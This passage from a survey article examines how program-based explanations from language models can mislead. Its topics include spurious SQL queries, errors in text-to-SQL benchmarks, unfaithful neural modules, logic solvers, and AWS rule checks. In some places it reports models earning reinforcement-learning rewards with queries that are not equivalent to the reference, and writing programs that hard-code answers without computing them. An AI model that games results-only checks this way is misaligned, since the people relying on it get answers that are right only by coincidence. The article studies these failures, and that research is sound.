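Gao and colleagues describe PAL's answers as guaranteed to be accurate if the program is correct. This is true, but the model still has to write a correct program, which is the hardest part. In their bakery example, chain-of-thought prompting gave the wrong answer, 62, because the model subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them. The arithmetic was correct (200 − 132 − 6 = 62), so a program with the same wrong sign would also return 62, and the interpreter would report no error.

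Pasupat and Liang give a similar case. One candidate query for the question about Greece, again slightly simplified, is `R[Year].argmax(Type.Row, Index)`, which takes the last row of the whole table and returns 2012. The query is valid but does not filter for Greece. Execution can't detect this omission because the question is not an input to the interpreter.

A reader can compare the program with the question, but will probably rely on the names in it, which the interpreter doesn't check either. If the model had stored the number of loaves sold in a variable called `loaves_left`, the program would run in the same way. Meaningful names do help the model write good programs. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with single letters in the examples they gave the model, its score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. Adding comments that described each variable brought the score back up to 69.0%.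 Names and comments are useful to both the model and the reader, but like any other text a model writes about its work, they may be inaccurate.

The code shows the calculation, but not why the model decided to add the returned loaves. *RM-PoT* (2025), which describes a later version of Program of Thoughts, therefore goes too far in stating that generated code can clearly show a language model's reasoning process.

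The data may also be false. If the table had 2000 where it should have 2004, the query would return 2000. When a model copies the data into the program itself, it can copy the wrong number, and this turns out to be common. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to questions about financial reports:

| What was wrong | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The program used the wrong values | 47% |
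| The program combined the values wrongly | 33% |
| Both | 15% |
| Nothing (the answer was probably right) | 5% |

In 62% of these failures, a value was wrong, and a reader can't find that error by studying the program's logic. The reader has to look the number up in the report, and a line such as `revenue = 4210` doesn't show where to find it. A query that runs directly on a database avoids copying values into the program, but it can still select the wrong column.

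Execution also does not make the primitives understandable. Most people can filter a table by country by hand. The steps of BreakRC look just as simple, but each one relies on a search and a neural network, so a reader cannot tell from the steps why the system settled on a particular sitcom. Neural module networks have the same weakness, since each module is itself a small neural network. Exact primitives can also be hard to understand. Programs of Thoughts sometimes call an equation solver, which gives a reliable result by a method most users couldn't follow.

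Smaller steps might help, but they can also introduce errors. For questions answered from text, Wolfson and colleagues introduced a coarser version of QDMR, in which one step might return the actress who played a certain character in a certain sitcom. They could have split this step into finding actresses, filtering them by character and then filtering by sitcom, but the long phrase often matches a phrase in the text, and each extra step would give the reading model another chance to make a mistake.

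In a long task, errors can also arise outside the programs. An agent may misread the question at the start and then run ten programs without error. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) review methods for keeping errors from spreading from one step to the next. They conclude that tools make selected operations executable, but that existing results don't establish that errors decrease over the whole process.

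### Questions that depend on knowing a fact

Programs explain a question well when the difficulty lies in combining operations. Another of Gao and colleagues' examples lists some furniture, three fridges and five kinds of vegetable in a jumbled order, and asks how many vegetables there are. Their program stores each vegetable with its quantity and adds up the quantities:

```
vegetables = {'potato': 2, 'cauliflower': 1, 'lettuce head': 1,
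              'cabbage': 1, 'onion': 2}
answer = sum(vegetables.values())    # 7
```

The interpreter does the addition, but the model has already classified which items are vegetables. That is harmless here because everyone agrees that potatoes are vegetables and fridges are not. If the list had included a tomato, the only debatable step would be the model's choice to include it in the first line or leave it out, and the program would contain no reason for that choice.

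With some questions, almost nothing is left for the program to do. Take the question of whether a candle could burn in the open on the surface of the Moon. It couldn't, because a candle flame needs oxygen and the Moon has practically no atmosphere. A model could write this as a program:

```
flame_needs = "oxygen"
moon_surface_has = []                       # practically no air
answer = flame_needs in moon_surface_has    # False
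```

The program runs, and all the guarantees of execution apply to it. But only the third line computes anything, and that computation is trivial. Everything a person might not know is in the first two lines, which the model simply wrote down. If the model had listed oxygen among the things found on the Moon, the program would have returned True. A more elaborate program wouldn't help, since the question doesn't involve any further operations.

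Chen and colleagues expected this limitation. They conjectured that Program of Thoughts would not be the best choice for commonsense questions, such as those in the StrategyQA dataset, and that reasoning in words would suit a wider range of problems. They didn't test this, but the candle example shows why it is plausible. Someone who doubts the answer needs a source for the claim about flames or the claim about the Moon, and supporting facts provide one.

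Many questions need both a program and a text passage to explain their answers. Wolfson and colleagues mention a question that asks for the political parties of the most densely populated country. A database query can find the country by comparing population densities, and that query best explains the step. If the parties are listed only in an article about the country, the second step needs a passage that a reader can check.

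## Programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason

A program can run without error and return the right answer but still be a bad explanation. It may reach the answer only by coincidence. One of its primitives may do something other than its name suggests. Or the model may have worked out the answer itself and written it into the program, leaving the interpreter nothing to compute.

### Two queries with the same result

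Suppose a clinic keeps the following table, and someone asks how many patients have had an X-ray.

| Visit | Patient | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | X-ray |
| 2 | Ben | X-ray |
| 3 | Cleo | Blood test |
| 4 | Dev | X-ray |

A system might write either of these queries:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT Patient) FROM Visits WHERE Test = 'X-ray';   -- 3
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Visits WHERE Test = 'X-ray';                  -- 3
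```

The first query counts patients and the second counts X-rays. Both return 3 because no patient in the table has had two X-rays. If we change visit 3 to a second X-ray for Ana, the first query still returns 3 (Ana, Ben and Dev), but the second returns 4. The second query is a spurious program. It doesn't compute what the question asks for, but we couldn't tell this from its result on the original table.

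A spurious program may have nothing to do with the question. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, give the example of asking how many nations in an Olympic medal table won more than ten silver medals. The answer is 5, which is also Japan's rank in the table, so a program that looks up Japan's rank returns the right answer.

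A program may correctly answer how many nations won silver medals by looking up Japan's rank. The program accurately records how the machine computed the answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer is true, since Japan's rank has no bearing on how many nations won silver. It would probably return a wrong number on another year's table. Such programs also do harm when a parser learns from answers alone, because the parser may learn to look up ranks when it should count.

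### True-or-false answers

Coincidences are much more common when there are only two possible answers. Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, worked with NLVR, a collection in which the task is to judge whether a sentence about a picture of colored shapes is true. If a wrong program has a 1/2 chance of being right about any one picture, and the pictures are independent tests, its chance of surviving k pictures is

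1/2 × 1/2 × ... × 1/2 = 1/2ᵏ.

NLVR pairs each sentence with four pictures, so Goldman and colleagues accepted a program only if it gave the right answer for all four. This cuts a wrong program's chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. Of 1,000 wrong programs, about 500 would pass a test on one picture, 63 on four, and one on ten.

The calculation is too optimistic for programs that are nearly right. For example, a program for the sentence "There are 2 black blocks" that checks for at least two is wrong only on pictures with three or more black blocks. If one picture in ten has that many, the program answers correctly on all four pictures 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and it would take many more pictures to reveal the error.

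### Filtering out spurious programs

Goldman and colleagues also compared sentences with the same structure by replacing specific words with their types. "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" became one pattern with slots for the comparison, number, color and shape. The parser could then favor program patterns that had worked for many sentences, because a pattern that is right once by luck is unlikely to keep being right. The researchers annotated 106 patterns by hand, and with these the parser reached 82.5% accuracy, 14.7 points above the previous best.

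Lee and colleagues look for outliers among the candidate programs. For NLVR, the process is:

1. Collect the programs that give the right answer on all four of the sentence's own pictures.
2. Run each of them on about 80 other pictures, chosen because their sentences resemble this one.
3. For each picture, note the answer that most of the programs give.
4. Score each program by how often it agrees with that majority.
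5. Discard programs that score below 0.8.

The extra pictures don't need to be labelled with the right answers because the method relies on correct programs agreeing with one another and wrong ones going wrong in different ways. Lee and colleagues checked the programs for 30 sentences by hand. Of the programs that the filter discarded, 99.5% were spurious, but it caught only 40% of the spurious ones. A stricter cut-off of 1.0 caught 82%, but the parser performed worse when trained with it, perhaps because a strict filter discards too many good programs early in training. With the looser cut-off, the share of sentences that the parser judged correctly on all four pictures rose only from 74.0% to 75.2%.

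The filter fails when most candidate programs share a mistake. For "There are 2 black blocks", two programs had perfect scores. One checked for at least two black blocks, and the other only checked whether the picture contained any object, which is true of every picture in the collection. The correct program, which checked for exactly two, scored 0.62, so the filter discarded it. Pasupat and Liang avoided this weakness in 2016 by paying people to answer the question on altered tables, which costs more but doesn't depend on what most programs do.

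Another approach compares programs for related sentences. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, so their programs should share the part that translates it. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) gave a program extra reward during training if it translated the phrase the same way as candidate programs for the other sentence.

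This only works if the formal language has one way to express the phrase, and the existing language often had two. It used one function to count the colors of objects in the whole picture and another to count them inside a box, so "items of at least two different colors" had two translations. Gupta and colleagues removed such special-purpose functions. Most of the improvement came from this change, which alone raised the share of development-set sentences judged correctly on all four pictures from 64.8% to 73.6%. Adding the extra reward raised it to 75.9%.

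### Spurious queries in current benchmarks

BIRD and Spider 2.0, two widely used benchmarks for translating questions into SQL (now called "text-to-SQL"), rely on execution accuracy. A program runs the system's query and a human-written reference query on the same database and compares the results. A spurious query can pass this test. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes a query that leaves out the condition "salary above 50,000" and passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a case of the clinic mistake, in which a query without a required DISTINCT passed because the database happened to contain no duplicates.

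*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which two queries return different results. It turns the queries into a logical formula that has a solution only if such a database exists. An automatic solver then looks for one with at most five rows per table. For example, a query for IDs above 1 and a query for IDs above 2 return different results on a table whose only row has the ID 2. When such a database exists within the size limit, the solver typically finds it in seconds.

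The search lowered the scores of ten systems on BIRD by between 10 and 14 points. The system with the highest official score fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and from first place to fourth, because 207 of its queries matched the reference on BIRD's database but not on one that the solver built. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, even though the solver could handle only about half of the queries it needed to check.

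Some of these queries were right. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the top system's mismatches by hand and judged the system's query wrong in only 26%. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the human-written reference was wrong. If the sample is representative, the system got about 54 of the 207 queries wrong, which would lower its score by 3.5 points instead of 13.5.

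One of these reference queries was itself a spurious program. The question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, and the annotator wrote this condition:

```
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The annotator presumably meant to exclude patients whose result was "-" or "+-". But the database treats the second half of the condition, the bare text `'+-'`, as false, so the query excludes only "-". It still returns the same birthday on BIRD's data as a query that excludes both. All ten systems wrote queries that weren't equivalent to the annotator's reference query.

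The solver's test is also stricter than some users need. It may use a database that could never exist to tell two queries apart, such as one with repeat X-rays at a clinic that never gives them. At that clinic, the query that counts X-rays would always return the right number of patients, though it would still be a poor explanation of the answer.

### Errors in the reference queries

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, January 2026) reported a larger audit. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model ran up to 30 test queries on each example and wrote a report, and SQL experts then checked every example it flagged. The experts found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from a version of Spider 2.0. The table gives the share of faulty examples that had each kind of error,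 and some had more than one kind.

| Kind of error | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not match question | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order | 29% | 49% |
| Query misreads the data | Editors of a post in place of its owner | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong background knowledge | "K-12" for grades 1 to 12, though it includes kindergarten | 11% | 12% |
| Ambiguous question | "Diagnosis" is a column in two tables | 30% | 24% |

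To see how much this affected the leaderboard, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. The relative change in accuracy ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved by as many as nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Twelve of its answers changed from wrong to right on examples where only the reference query needed correcting. In 11 of those, its original query already matched the corrected reference, so it had been right before the correction.

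The systems ranked very similarly on the uncorrected sample and on BIRD's full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). The correlation between the rankings on the uncorrected and corrected samples was only 0.32, which is good evidence that the errors distort the leaderboard. The corrected ranking isn't reliable either, because a system's score on 100 questions could easily be off by nine or ten points.

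Six of the corrections changed the data so that wrong queries would stop passing. One question asked which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, and the reference query sorted the lap times as text. This works as long as the minutes have a single digit. Jin and Zhu added a driver with a time of "11:00.365", which sorts before "2:05.000" as text because 1 comes before 2. A query that sorts the times this way now misses the slowest lap. These changes had little effect on the ranking, so the errors in the questions and reference queries mattered more.

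Other corrections have kept queries that return the right result only by coincidence. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 examples in BIRD's development set, but kept the original query whenever it returned the same result as a better one, because the benchmark scores only results.

Spurious queries are also a problem in reinforcement learning, which often rewards a model when its query returns the same result as the reference query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) measured this while training Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. On average, 32.8% of the rewards went to queries that a solver showed were not equivalent to the reference, and this share didn't fall during training. In one case, the model averaged the prices of individual items when the question called for the average order total. The results matched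 because each of the customer's orders contained a single item.

Models also learn the annotators' mistakes. A model that Zhu and Choi trained on uncorrected examples used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. They had experts check 2,500 training examples and found errors in 61%. They also reduced the reward whenever the solver could distinguish the two queries. After training with the corrected examples, this reward and another described below, Kimi-K2.6 scored 93.8% on a fully corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev. The usual estimate of human performance on BIRD is 93.0%.

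### Modules that do not match their names

In SQL, the meaning of COUNT is fixed, so anyone who knows the language can find the mistake in the clinic query. In a neural module network, each primitive is a module, a small neural network that learns its operation during training. These networks can answer questions about photographs and text, which SQL can't query directly. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is:

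```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The `find` module gives each region of the picture a probability of showing a dog. The `filter` module should keep those probabilities high only for black dogs. The `count` module turns each set of probabilities into a number, and `equal` compares the two numbers. Training usually corrects only the final answer, so nothing ensures that `find` learns to find dogs.

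*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module in a network performs the step it is named for. In one example, the picture showed two dogs, one of which wasn't black. The network correctly judged the sentence about the picture false, but its `find` module had missed one of the dogs. `find` was apparently doing part of the filtering as well.

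Researchers measured this problem on NLVR2, a dataset in which a model must judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around what each module in the program should have picked out. The researchers used an F1 score to compare the modules' choices with these boxes. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only among regions proposed by a separate object detector. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so a low score meant the modules had chosen the wrong regions.

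| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| `count` adds up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| As above, with pretraining and isolated words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The flexible `count` module had access to the visual features of each region, so it could learn to find and filter the dogs by itself. Training then did little to make the earlier modules perform their own steps. A module that only adds up probabilities can't bypass them this way, but it makes other mistakes. If 20 regions each have a 5% chance of showing a dog, it counts one dog. The third version, which also has no access to the visual features, avoids this by learning to ignore unlikely and overlapping regions.

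For the last version, Subramanian and colleagues made two more changes. They first trained `find` and `filter` on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from another collection, which records where the objects are. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because most language models represent a word partly by the words around it. Otherwise, `find[car]` in a sentence about a red car can learn to find only red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]` to remove. Together, the changes raised the F1 score to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the flexible version. The F1 score improved greatly, but it was still only about half of what was possible.

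Subramanian and colleagues also tested networks on DROP, a collection of questions about passages of text that often require counting or arithmetic. Annotators marked the words that each module should have selected in 215 questions. If a module gives the i-th marked phrase a total probability pᵢ, its score is

−Σ log pᵢ,

so lower is better. Training the modules that look for numbers and dates with extra labels lowered the average score from 11.2 to 6.5. This cost nothing, as answer F1 rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7.

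Some versions of the network had an `extract-answer` module, which picks the answer straight from the passage. A program with only this module doesn't show how the network reached its answer, and the other modules learn nothing from questions answered this way. Removing it improved the modules' score from 9.5 to 6.9, where lower is better, but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8. Having too few modules can also cause problems. Without a module for choosing the largest number, `find[touchdown]` has to find only the longest touchdown.

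More faithful modules helped with new kinds of question in one experiment but not in others. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained a network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Extra labels for the modules raised its F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. But on NLVR2, the version with the least faithful modules tended to perform best on new combinations of steps.

These scores measure whether modules do what a person would expect from their names, which differs slightly from faithfulness in the usual sense. The output of `find` does go to the next module and affect the answer, so a reader who could see what each module had learned would have a faithful explanation. But the reader sees only the program, where the name `find` misdescribes what the module computes.

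Some databases let an SQL query call an AI model as one of its steps, and that step is as opaque as a module in a neural module network, an approach now mostly of historical interest. *The Stochastic Shift* tested automatic evaluation of these queries on two systems. Evaluation by comparing results accepted only 36% of the correct queries on BigQuery and 25% on ThalamusDB, probably because a model can give different replies to the same request. Evaluation improved when the researchers checked the ordinary SQL and the AI step separately.

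### Programs that leave out the reasoning

A model can also write a program that contains almost no computation, as in this example from Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*:

```
def solution():
    x = 6    # lcm of 3 and 2
    return x
```

The program returns 6, the least common multiple of 3 and 2, without calculating it. The only hint of a reason is in the comment, which the interpreter ignores.

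Al-Khalili and colleagues sorted programs for mathematical problems into six classes:

- **Conceptual:** the program calls a library function for the relevant concept, such as `math.lcm`.
- **Primitive:** it uses basic operations because the problem needs nothing more.
- **From scratch:** it contains its own version of a library function.
- **Brute force:** it tries all possible values until one fits.
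- **Disorganized:** its steps don't form a coherent method.
- **No logic:** it returns an answer without any steps that produce it.

They call the first three classes grounded, because their programs apply mathematical rules, and the last three ungrounded. They used school problems from the ASDiv collection, leaving out the simple ones and keeping those on topics such as common multiples and systems of equations. The table gives the share of ungrounded programs and the accuracy of two of the classes, all in percent.

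| Model | Ungrounded | Accuracy, conceptual | Accuracy, no logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 91.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14 | 90.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4 | 26 | 86 | 63.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 29 | 48 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 35.7 | 57.5 |

For the two weakest models, programs without logic were right more often than programs that called a library function. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized the answers. The models may have memorized some, but a model can work out the least common multiple of 3 and 2 without having seen the question before. Models may also be more likely to write down an answer directly when the problem is easy. The library programs also failed because the models called functions for the wrong concept, which happened in 18 of the 20 library programs the researchers examined from these two models.

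On MATH500, a harder collection that includes competition problems, the share of ungrounded programs doubled for the three models tested, and the share of conceptual ones fell by half. Many of GPT-4o-mini's programs without logic contained a solution only in the comments. These programs are explanations in words, and running them guarantees only that the interpreter returns the number on the last line.

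These percentages are approximate, because an automatic classifier sorted most of the programs and it agreed with human labels only 81% of the time. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models do this. The problem remains, though, because a reward for the right result is the same whether or not the program contains the reasoning.

Zhu and Choi had a similar problem with Kimi-K2.6 in 2026. Training that rewarded only results didn't teach the model to use the notes that explain how to interpret BIRD's questions. One note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model's query accepted anything below 5. Ignored notes accounted for 8 of the 33 errors the researchers examined. They then penalized the model unless it wrote out what each note required and checked its query against those requirements, after which ignored notes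 accounted for 1 of 23 errors.

### Brute-force search

Brute force was the most common ungrounded method for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, making up 20% and 26% of all their programs on ASDiv. Take the problem of finding the smallest positive number that is divisible by both 12 and 18:

```
n = 1
while n % 12 != 0 or n % 18 != 0:
    n = n + 1
answer = n    # 36
```

This program's condition means exactly what the question means, so the program isn't spurious. It also accurately describes how the machine found the answer. It proves that the answer is right, too, because the loop rejected every number from 1 to 35 before it stopped.

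But it doesn't explain mathematically why the answer is 36. Since 12 = 2² × 3 and 18 = 2 × 3², any number divisible by both must be divisible by 2² × 3² = 36. Someone who understands this can solve similar problems without a search. For 12 and 30, the answer is 2² × 3 × 5 = 60.

The call `math.lcm(12, 18)` doesn't give this reason either. It names the right concept, which makes the program easier to check, but it shows even less than the loop does about why the answer is 36. Al-Khalili and colleagues' distinction is therefore a better guide to whether a program uses a recognized method than to how much it explains.

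A search proves less when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose the question is which positive whole numbers x satisfy x² = 2ˣ, and the model writes:

```
answer = [x for x in range(1, 101) if x**2 == 2**x]    # [2, 4]
```

The answer is right, but the program checked only the numbers up to 100. We need an argument to rule out the rest. At x = 5, 2ˣ is 32 and x² is 25. Each time x increases by 1 from there, 2ˣ doubles but x² is multiplied by at most (6/5)², or 1.44, so 2ˣ stays larger. A longer search couldn't replace this short inference chain, because there would always be larger numbers left to check.

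## Logic programs and query provenance

A logic program is a set of facts and rules that a computer can execute. It belongs to both of the survey's kinds of explanation because its facts and rules support the answer, as in a knowledge-based explanation, and running them produces the answer, as in an operational explanation.

### The Watts question in Prolog

The question about Erik Watts's father takes three lines in Prolog, the language for logical search that NELLIE also uses:

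```
father(bill_watts, erik_watts).
born(bill_watts, may_5_1939).
father_born(Child, Date) :- father(Man, Child), born(Man, Date).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, in which capitalised words are variables, `:-` means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and". It states that a child's father was born on a certain date if some man is the child's father and that man was born on that date. To ask the question, a user types `father_born(erik_watts, Date)`. Prolog then works backwards:

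1. It matches the question with the rule, which sets `Child` to Erik Watts and leaves two conditions to prove.
2. It matches `father(Man, erik_watts)` with the first fact, which sets `Man` to Bill Watts.
3. It matches `born(bill_watts, Date)` with the second fact, which sets `Date` to May 5, 1939.
4. No conditions remain, so it prints the date.

Like Prolog, Entailer chains backwards, but it uses a neural network to predict whether a conclusion follows, whereas Prolog accepts a step only if the symbols match exactly.

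The earlier two-step program called `find_father` and `birth_date` but showed none of the facts they relied on. Here the facts are lines of the program. The same program can also answer other questions. If a user types `father_born(Who, may_5_1939)`, Prolog runs the same three lines in the other direction and returns Erik Watts.

However, the program does not record the inference that HotpotQA's "Bill Watts" and "William F. Watts Jr." are the same person, or the reason for it. Whoever wrote the two facts had already made that inference when they used `bill_watts` in both.

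### Logic and control

In 1979 the logician Robert Kowalski summed up the idea behind logic programs as "algorithm = logic + control". The logic is the knowledge that the program states, which determines what the program means. The control is the strategy for using that knowledge, and it affects only how efficiently the program runs.

Suppose we swap the two conditions in the rule:

```
father_born(Child, Date) :- born(Man, Date), father(Man, Child).
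```

This has the same meaning, since "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A". But Prolog takes conditions from left to right, so it picks a person with a recorded date of birth, checks whether he is Erik's father, and moves on to the next if he isn't. With a million birth dates on file, it might try them all. The original rule finds Bill Watts first and then looks up one date.

The finished proof consists of the same two facts and one rule in both cases. It shows why the answer is true, regardless of the order of the search. Someone who wants to know how the machine computed the answer, perhaps because it took an hour, also needs the search order and the failed attempts. So the two kinds of explanation remain distinct even when one text serves as both, because the knowledge-based explanation is the proof, while a full operational explanation also includes the control.

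Control can even decide whether an answer appears at all. The first HotpotQA sentence calls Erik the son of Bill, so a careful programmer might record that fact and add rules for converting between the two relations:

```
father(Man, Child) :- son(Child, Man).
son(Child, Man) :- father(Man, Child).
son(erik_watts, bill_watts).
```

All three lines are true as long as the data covers only sons. But when Prolog searches for Erik's father, the first rule makes it search for a man whose son is Erik, and the second makes it search for Erik's father again, so it loops forever without reaching the fact on the third line. If we move the fact above the rules, Prolog finds Bill Watts immediately. Checking only the logic would not reveal the problem, because the order of the lines doesn't affect whether they are true.

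### Translating a question for a solver

Few people want to write their questions in Prolog, so researchers use language models to translate them. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage system. A language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver (a program that searches for proofs or solutions) works on the translation, and a final component turns the result back into words.

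In PAL and Program of Thoughts the model writes a procedure, whereas in Logic-LM it only describes the problem, supplying the logic and leaving the control to the solver. Pan and colleagues chose this design because logical reasoning often involves trying out hypotheses, going case by case and eliminating options, which are awkward to write as a sequence of commands.

A small version of one of their examples has three books on a shelf. The red book is leftmost, and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. If we number the positions from the left, a translation is:

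```
red, yellow, blue ∈ {1, 2, 3}, all different
red = 1
blue > yellow
```

Three books can be arranged in six ways. The second line leaves two of these arrangements and the third leaves one, so the solver returns red 1, yellow 2, blue 3. If the model had written `blue < yellow`, the solver would have returned red 1, blue 2, yellow 3, without any error message.

Logic-LM uses a different solver for each type of problem. For rules such as "if the circuit is complete and has the light bulb, the bulb is glowing", it uses an expert system that chains through them much as Prolog does. For first-order logic, it uses the theorem prover Prover9. If a solver reports an error, the language model receives the message and tries again. This repairs formulas that the solver can't process, but a mistake such as a reversed inequality goes uncorrected because it doesn't trigger an error.

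On five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM improved on the language model's direct answers by an average of 39.2% and on chain-of-thought prompting by 18.4%. Other systems from 2023 divide the work similarly. LINC also translates problems into first-order logic for Prover9, and SatLM writes constraints for a solver. Faithful Chain-of-Thought has the model break a question into smaller ones in English and write code for each, which an interpreter or solver then runs.

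Pan and colleagues claim that reasoning is faithful whenever the language model has translated the problem correctly. Faithfulness, as this field usually defines it, does not require a correct translation. With the reversed inequality, the formulas and the solver still accurately show how the machine reached its answer. However, the formulas no longer match the question, so they cannot show why the answer is true.

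### Newer systems

Logic-LM's designers decided in advance which solver to use for which problems. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose the solver. (Two of the researchers, Valentino and Freitas, also co-wrote the 2020 survey.) GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the full system and for GPT-4o answering directly, in both cases after identifying the type of reasoning.

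| Problems | GPT-4o directly | GPT-4o with solvers |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (rules about invented characters) | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| ProofWriter (chains of simple rules) | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 74.4 | 95.6 |
| TREC (matching patients to clinical trials) | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| FOLIO (expert-written, in natural wording) | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| All five mixed | 75.1 | 92.1 |

The solvers helped most where the sentences were already close to formulas. On FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied and need first-order logic, the system did worse than the model alone. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 52.0% on FOLIO with a solver and 73.5% when it reasoned in symbols without one. The solver's reasoning was as reliable on FOLIO as elsewhere, so the likely cause is translation, as Xu and colleagues also conclude. Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did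 even worse, scoring between 8.0% and 26.2% on the mixed set. Invalid formulas caused 60% to 80% of their errors. Training on GPT-4o's translations raised their scores to between 41.0% and 59.6%.

Translating less at a time can reduce the risk of a bad translation. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to grid puzzles, in which the solver must work out, say, which of three people owns which pet. The language model makes one claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. A program rules out the cat for everyone else, fills in any value that this forces, and rejects claims that contradict earlier ones. A second version also gives the model a hint after each step, naming the unresolved item with the fewest options left.

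With Claude Haiku, the first version solved 12 of 14 puzzles and the second solved all 14. When the model had to translate a whole puzzle into solver code at once, as in Logic-LM, it solved none. That failure is probably due more to the model and the set-up than to the method, since Xu and colleagues got 95.6% on ordering puzzles by translating whole problems with GPT-4o. When the two components were tested separately, hints alone led to a perfect score and checking alone reached 72%. In Kowalski's terms, the model mostly needed help with control, since its individual deductions were usually right once something pointed it to the next one.

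The resulting list of claims is easier to follow than a solver's output, but its guarantee is weaker. The program checks only that each claim is consistent with the earlier ones, not that it follows from the clues. If the clues used so far rule out only the dog for Alice, the program could accept "Alice has the cat" as a step, even though she might have the fish.

### Checking a chatbot against written rules

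AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that combines translation and solving in order to check a chatbot's answers against an organisation's own rules. It became generally available in August 2025, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives its accuracy at detecting correct responses as "up to 99%". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process:

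1. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. The service extracts variables and rules from it, for example that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

2. An employee writes that she is full-time, has been there for 18 months and wants to know if she can take leave. The chatbot answers that she can.
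3. Several language models independently translate this exchange. The premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.
4. If enough of the translations agree, a solver compares the claim with the rules. Here it reports that the claim is valid and lists the rule that proves it.

The report is a good knowledge-based explanation because it states the facts, cites the rule and rests on a proof. It doesn't explain how the chatbot arrived at its answer, because the chatbot had written the answer before the check began.

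The proof also depends on exactly what the rule states. Suppose another full-time employee has been there for six months, and the chatbot tells him he isn't eligible. The handbook is probably meant to limit eligibility to people with more than 12 months' service. But the rule states that those people qualify without excluding anyone else, so the solver can neither prove nor refute the chatbot's answer. It would return "satisfiable", meaning the claim could be true or false. The bean-plant explanation had the same kind of gap.

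AWS's documentation describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation step may contain errors. One safeguard is a confidence score, which is the share of models that produced equivalent translations. This catches errors that only some of the models make. If the description of `tenureMonths` were so vague that every model translated "2 years" as 2 instead of 24, the confidence score would be high despite the error.

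A translation can also leave out part of a claim. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, so a developer who reads only the verdict would miss the problem.

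AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced tools that rewrite unclear variable descriptions and change a set of rules until it passes the customer's tests. This should save work, but rules that pass a few tests can still be wrong on other cases, as a spurious program can be.

### What a checked proof leaves open

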